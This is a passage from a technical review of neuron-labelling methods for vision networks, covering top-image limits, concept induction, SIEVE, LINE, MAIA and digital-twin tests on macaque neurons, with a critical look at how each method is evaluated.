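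In three examples from ResNet-50, the patches that suppressed a neuron came from a class similar to the one that activated it. Border Collies activated one neuron, and parts of Leonbergers, another dog breed, suppressed it. This would help the network distinguish the two breeds. A label such as "Border Collie" would be correct but would leave out the suppression by Leonbergers.

This can matter in practice. Hesse and colleagues trained a classifier on skin images in which every benign lesion had a colourful patch next to it and no malignant one did. They then used an existing method to stop the classifier from relying on the patches. It still recognised 88% of malignant lesions without a patch, but only 17% of those with one, because it had learned to treat a missing patch as a sign of malignancy. The top images for its "malignant" output would show lesions without patches, so a label based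 on them would be unlikely to mention patches. When the team also trained the classifier to ignore the absence of patches, it recognised 43% of the malignant lesions that had one.

A comparison set could reveal a concept that suppresses the neuron if it included images of that concept. However, the usual prompt instructs the describing model to report only what the activating images have and the comparison images lack, which excludes any concept that appears only in the comparison images. The prompt would also have to request what the comparison images have and the activating images lack.

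Linear Explanations would also miss most of these concepts. Hesse and colleagues point out that for many networks it uses activations after negative values are set to zero. It also builds its explanations from the concepts with the highest weights, so a concept with a negative weight is unlikely to be included.

### Whether top images are enough for sparse autoencoder features

Sparse autoencoder features tend to have a narrower meaning than neurons, so their top images might be enough to describe them. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest this and expect methods based on language models to do better on such features, though their crowd study did not include any of these features.

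In *SuperActivators*, Goldberg, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied concept vectors, which are directions in a network's activations that stand for concepts people understand. They concluded that only activations in the tail of the distribution reliably signal the concept. If the same is true of sparse autoencoder features, weak activations would be mostly noise, and including them would make a description worse. The network might still use those activations, however, so the top images could still give an incomplete account of a feature's effect.

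Sparsity also removes much of the range that top images leave out, because a sparse feature is zero for most images. Setting a feature to zero has no effect where it is already zero, so if a feature is active for 4% of 50,000 images, its whole impact comes from those 2,000. But 15 top images are still less than 1% of the 2,000, and Oikarinen and Weng measured top impact only for ordinary channels, so we don't know how a sparse feature's impact is spread among its active images.

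Even when a neuron or feature has a single meaning, its top images may not be typical of what it responds to. Neuron 140 in ResNet-50 responds almost only to birds, but more strongly to some kinds than others. A label based on its top images could easily name one kind and miss the others. For sparse autoencoder features, Meissen and colleagues found that the most extreme images worked well for faces but not for tissue or satellite images.

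A direct comparison between neurons and features would help settle the question, but Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) note that few studies have asked people to make one.

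## Testing and revising a description with new images

Testing a description on the images that produced it is circular. If a model describes what nine photographs of cats in cartons share, its description will fit all nine, whether it is "cats", "cartons" or "indoor photographs". A perfect score only shows that the model followed its instructions. The description might fit just as well if the neuron represented nothing in particular, as with the random directions that Bolukbasi and colleagues tested.

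New images from the same collection are better, but they can contain the same confounder, such as cats appearing with cartons. A stronger test is to use the description to choose images and then measure how the neuron responds to them. An image search for "carton", or a request to an image generator, should return mostly cartons without cats. If these images activate the neuron strongly, the cats are incidental.

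### Testing labels with an image search

Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods for Hidden Neuron Activation Analysis*, tested neuron labels with an image search. They trained a network to sort photographs into ten kinds of scene, such as bathrooms and streets, and labelled the 64 neurons in its last hidden layer. For each neuron, they collected the images with at least 80% of its maximum activation and those with at most 20%. A program then used lists of the objects in each image to search about two million categories from Wikipedia for one that fit the first group but not the second. This method, called concept induction, uses logical rules instead of a language model.

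They then entered each label in Google Images and downloaded around 100 to 200 images. They ran 80% of these images through the network and kept the label if at least 80% of those they ran activated the neuron. The labels of 20 neurons passed, and they used the remaining 20% of the images for a second test.

In the second test, neuron 1, labelled "cross walk", activated on 91.49% of the matching pictures (43 of 47) and on 28.94% of pictures found with other labels. Neuron 0, labelled "building", activated on 80.95% of the matching pictures but also on 73.40% of the others. Its average activation was 2.08 for buildings and 1.81 for the other pictures, a difference that could be due to chance. "Building" had passed the first test because the 80% rule applies only to matching pictures.

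These percentages depend on what counts as activating the neuron. The paper's table captions give a threshold of 80% of the neuron's maximum, but the threshold used appears to have been any activation above zero. In the table of concept-induction results, the median activation on other pictures is zero whenever fewer than half of them count as activating, and above zero whenever more than half do, as we would expect with a threshold of zero. A follow-up by Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024), *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, confirms this by listing the first test's figures for "building" under "above zero".

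The follow-up also tries higher thresholds. The table shows the percentage of pictures of other things that activate each neuron.

| Neuron and label | Above zero | Above 20% of maximum | Above 40% | Above 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, "cross walk" | 28.2 | 6.8 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 0, "building" | 72.3 | 39.6 | 12.0 | 2.3 |
| 43, "central reservation" | 85.0 | 58.0 | 19.7 | 2.9 |

A higher threshold removes most false alarms, but it would also miss some matching pictures. For neuron 0, it would probably miss most of the buildings, because their activations are barely higher than those of other pictures.

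A high percentage of matching pictures is weak evidence for a label when the neuron activates on most pictures of any kind. Neuron 43 does, so nearly any label would pass. It activates on more than 90% of the pictures for "central reservation" (the strip between the two sides of a motorway), "highways", "outdoor urban scene" and "mountain".

Dalal and colleagues call the percentages in the table "error margins" and interpret them as the chance that a label is wrong when its neuron activates. But that chance also depends on how common the labelled thing is. A neuron labelled "buffet" exceeds 20% of its maximum activation on 12.4% of pictures without a buffet, so they conclude that at most about 12.4% of its detections are wrong. If 1% of images showed a buffet, about 94% of the neuron's detections would be wrong, even if it exceeded that threshold on 84% of the buffet images.

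The comparison pictures also limit the test. Given the lists of objects for the high- and low-activating images, GPT-4 labelled neuron 1 "street scene". That label did about as well as "cross walk", with 90.5% of matching pictures and 30.4% of others activating the neuron. To choose between the two labels, we would need pictures of streets without crossings.

GPT-4's labels passed the first test for 27 neurons, compared with 20 for concept induction and eight for CLIP-Dissect. Dalal and colleagues still prefer concept induction, partly because 19 different labels from it passed, compared with 14 from GPT-4. Many of GPT-4's labels were broad, such as "bathroom" and "living room", two of the scenes the network had learned to recognise.

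An image search can also return unsuitable pictures. Dalal and colleagues show "cross walk" pictures that did not activate neuron 1. Most were computer-generated, and another showed mainly sky and a sign.

### Discarding labels that fail

A generator can produce pictures that an image search might not find. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* introduces SIEVE, a method that uses generated pictures to decide which labels to keep:

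1. Select neurons whose 99th-percentile activation is more than ten times their median activation.
2. Crop each neuron's top 20 images to the most active region, and sort the crops into clusters.
3. For each cluster, choose the two labels from a fixed vocabulary that have the highest average CLIP similarity to the crops.
4. Generate pictures of each label and measure its activation rate (the share of them that reach the neuron's top 1% of activations).
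5. Discard labels whose activation rate is below the average.

The first step is meant to skip neurons that respond to many different kinds of images. For example, SIEVE keeps a neuron with a median activation of 0.05 and a 99th percentile of 0.8, because the ratio is 16. It doesn't label a neuron with a median of 0.3 and a 99th percentile of 1.2, because the ratio is only 4.

With activation rates of 0.26 for "small round beards" and 0.98 for "curly dense coat", for example, SIEVE would probably keep only the coat.

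On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, SIEVE's average activation rate was 86.29%, about 1.5 times the 57.91% for CLIP-Dissect with the same word list. This comparison probably favours SIEVE, because discarding below-average labels raises the average even if no label improves. For example, if four labels have rates of 90%, 80%, 70% and 40%, the average is 70%, and dropping the last one raises it to 80%. The paper does not report whether the other methods' averages were filtered the same way, or whether those methods labelled only the neurons that SIEVE selected. If they labelled every neuron, their averages include the ones SIEVE skipped.

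The paper also measured SIEVE with some of its parts removed.

| Parts used | Average activation rate |
|---|---|
| None | 45.57% |
| Selection and clustering | 72.87% |
| Clustering and verification | 77.90% |
| Selection and verification | 81.52% |
| All three | 86.29% |

SIEVE does worse than CLIP-Dissect when it doesn't select neurons, group images or discard labels, so its lead comes from these three steps rather than from a better way of matching words to images. Varying the selection threshold from 4 to 12 changed the result by less than a point.

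Some evidence suggests that verification removes bad labels and doesn't just raise the average activation rate. For output neurons, whose correct labels are known, adding verification raised the labels' average CLIP similarity to the true class names from 0.766 to 0.791. This measure does not use the generated pictures, so the discarded labels were probably worse. The result is still about the same as CLIP-Dissect's 0.787.

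### Using the scores to write a better label

SIEVE can reject a label, but it can't suggest one outside its vocabulary. LINE, the method of Zaigrajew and colleagues, uses the results of each test to propose the next label. It keeps a scoreboard of labels, which starts with the five ImageNet classes whose photographs activate the neuron most and five random classes. It then repeats four steps ten times:

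1. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, receives the scoreboard and proposes a new label of one to three words.
2. The image generator Stable Diffusion XL makes five pictures of it.
3. The network processes the pictures, and the neuron's average activation becomes the label's score.
4. The label and its score go on the scoreboard.

At the end, the language model also proposes a label that summarises the top three. LINE scores the summary label in the same way and returns the label with the highest score of all.

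The language model never receives the neuron's top images, so it can't simply describe a confounder in them. For the carton neuron, the starting list might lead it to propose cats, but generated pictures of cats would score poorly.

In the loop for the weightlifting neuron, "pool table" started with a score of 0.88 and "dumbbell" with 0.72. The language model first repeated a label already on the list, then generated "flat surface", which scored only 0.11. In the third round it generated "weightlifting", which scored 1.46. The other seven rounds brought no improvement, and two of them repeated "dumbbell" and "barbell". The summary label, "table-based exercise", scored 0.66.

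Zaigrajew and colleagues also ran the loop for 20 rounds on two networks. Scores rose quickly for the first five or six rounds and kept rising until about the fifteenth, so ten rounds are probably too few for some neurons.

On CoSy, LINE's AUC was 0.97 for ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, compared with 0.87 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.85 for Describe-and-Dissect. But LINE optimises nearly the same thing that CoSy measures. LINE picks the label whose generated pictures activate the neuron most, and CoSy gives higher scores to labels whose generated pictures activate the neuron more than photographs do. Both used the same generator. Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge that they designed LINE's score to align with the benchmark. When they gave LINE a different generator, FLUX, the AUC fell to 0.95, still well above the other methods.

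Simulation correlation is a more independent test because it uses no generated images. The table compares the scores of LINE's final labels with those of the best label on its starting scoreboard, averaged over 100 neurons per network.

| Network | AUC, starting label | AUC, after the loop | Correlation, starting label | Correlation, after the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.063 | 0.057 |
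| ResNet-18, Places365 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.041 | 0.051 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.077 | 0.081 |
| ResNet-50, Places365 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.026 | 0.036 |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.031 | 0.026 |
| DINOv3 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.035 | 0.032 |

The loop raised the AUC for all six networks, but it raised the correlation for only three and lowered it for the others. The average correlation rose from 0.045 to 0.047. Pictures generated from the revised labels are clearly better at activating the neuron, but the revised labels hardly improve predictions of its activations on ordinary photographs.

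The language model's labels scored highest for 25% of neurons on average, and for 44% in one network. This doesn't prove that the starting list lacked suitable labels, because a new label only had to score higher on five generated pictures.

Zaigrajew and colleagues also tested some labels by using an image editor to remove the labelled object from real photographs. Removing a volcano or a steam train reduced the activation of the corresponding neuron to almost zero. This is good evidence that the object mattered in those photographs, because the rest of the scene stayed nearly the same. However, the editor sometimes left the object in place or changed something else, and some edited pictures had a different resolution, which may have lowered the activation on its own.

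### Letting an agent design the tests

LINE tests every label in the same way. In *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024) instead let a multimodal language model choose its own experiments. Their agent, MAIA, used GPT-4V to write short Python programs that ran the experiments and returned the images and activations. MAIA could then revise its hypothesis and write another program.

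MAIA often starts with the neuron's 15 top images from ImageNet and then tests its ideas on generated or edited pictures. In one experiment, it compared a bow tie on a pet with one on a child to test whether a neuron responded to the bow tie. In another, it added antelope horns to a picture of a horse. For the carton neuron, an agent could make two versions of a top image, one without the cat and one without the carton, and measure the activation for each. If the editor worked properly, the results would help show whether the neuron responds to a cat, a carton or a cat in a carton.

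Rott Shaham and colleagues compared MAIA with MILAN on 100 neurons from each of three networks, and on a quarter of those neurons with human experts who had the same tools as MAIA. GPT-4 turned each description into prompts for seven pictures that should activate the neuron and seven that should not, which made 42 prompts per neuron across the three descriptions. Another copy of GPT-4 then chose the seven prompts that best fitted each description and the seven that fitted it least. MAIA's descriptions predicted the activations better than MILAN's in all three networks, and often about as well as the experts'.

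This test is better at comparing descriptions than at showing whether any of them is right. If all three descriptions missed what the neuron responds to, the pictures would probably not show it either. The pictures that should not activate the neuron could also be very different from the rest, such as a red bus for a description about masks, so a description could score well despite being too broad. The team also built artificial neurons, whose correct descriptions were known, from a program that detects whatever a given text describes.

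MAIA chooses its own experiments, so it can pick ones that favour its first idea. Rott Shaham and colleagues report that it needs human guidance to avoid confirmation bias and conclusions based on too few images. To reduce the bias, MAIA can ask a new copy of GPT-4V to describe the images without showing it the earlier experiments.

The crowd study in *Beyond Top Activations* suggests that these experiments don't reliably produce better labels. MAIA ranked below CLIP-Dissect, even with the newer GPT-4o in place of GPT-4V. MAIA was also expensive, at about $65 for 100 ResNet-50 neurons and $116 for 100 vision transformer neurons. At those prices, a layer of 2,000 neurons would cost about $1,300 to $2,300. MAIA initially gave no description for about 10 of the ResNet neurons and 20 of the transformer neurons, so the team had to rerun it on them.

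The same study found that other multimodal models did not work well as MAIA's language model. They wrote code that failed to run, or ignored the images when the prompt was long. This may have improved since. In 2026, *AnyBottle* used a shorter version of MAIA's instructions for models that run on a local computer. The agent is told to run small experiments, with one to three prompts or edits at a time, and must answer after 25 rounds.

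### The same test on neurons in monkeys

*Letting the neural code speak* tested descriptions of 438 neurons from V1, an early visual area of the macaque brain, and 205 from V4, a later one. It used "digital twins", networks trained on neural recordings to predict each neuron's response to an image. It ran 1.2 million ImageNet images through the twins to find the 15 that most activate each neuron and the 15 that least activate it.

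Gemini 3.0 Pro captioned the images and used the captions to write one description of what activates the neuron and another of what suppresses it. To check how much information the captions had lost, the team generated new images from them and compared the two sets. The new images were much more similar to their originals than to random images, though some fine details changed.

For the main test, Gemini turned the descriptions into prompts, another model generated new pictures from them, and the twin predicted the neurons' responses. The team adjusted the position, size and orientation of each picture to suit the neuron. In V4, pictures from the activating descriptions drove 96.1% of neurons above the 95th percentile of their responses to natural images. Random images did this for only about 10% of neurons. Pictures from the suppressing descriptions drove 97.6% of neurons below the 5th percentile.

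The activating descriptions worked about as well in V1, but the suppressing descriptions worked for only 56% of neurons there. The team suggests that what suppresses these neurons may be harder to put into words. Given the success in V4, separately describing what suppresses a neuron could be useful for artificial networks too.

These results are strong for descriptions that nobody revised after the test. However, the researchers used the twin both to select the original images and to evaluate the new ones. If the twin's predictions about what activates a neuron are wrong, a description can pass the test and still not fit the monkey's actual neuron. Recording the monkeys' responses to the generated pictures would show whether the descriptions are right. Artificial networks don't have this problem because researchers can run the pictures through the network itself.

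### When new pictures mislead

A test with generated pictures can fail because of the generator. Zaigrajew and colleagues found that the generator struggled with abstract labels such as "weighted axis", which LINE proposed for the weightlifting neuron. Random changes to the lighting and camera angle, meant to add variety, could affect these pictures more than the label did. People can often spot such failures by looking at the pictures, but that is hard to do for thousands of neurons.

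A generator can also add things the label doesn't mention. If a neuron responds to stripes and the label is "zebra", every correct picture of a zebra will have stripes, so the label will pass. The same would happen with "tench" if the generator usually drew an angler holding the fish and the neuron responded to the angler. The generator learned from photographs, so it may reproduce the same associations that made the top images misleading. Testing related labels, such as "striped shirt" or "angler with a trout", would help, but a person or a model has to propose them.

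Unusual images make the problem worse. SIEVE's activation rate was 75.45% on a network trained on satellite images, compared with 84.40% on one trained on ordinary scenes. Zaigrajew and colleagues expect LINE to have similar trouble with medical and satellite images, because both the language model and the generator need to be able to handle the subject.

The result of revision also depends on the starting labels. LINE's language model builds on the highest-scoring labels, so for a polysemantic neuron it tends to refine one meaning and neglect the others. If none of the starting labels is close, it may never find the right subject. Zaigrajew and colleagues give this as one reason for the weak activations on a feature that LINE seems to have labelled "graduation attire". Starting from a description of the neuron's top images could give the loop a better first guess, but it could also reintroduce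 misleading details from those images.
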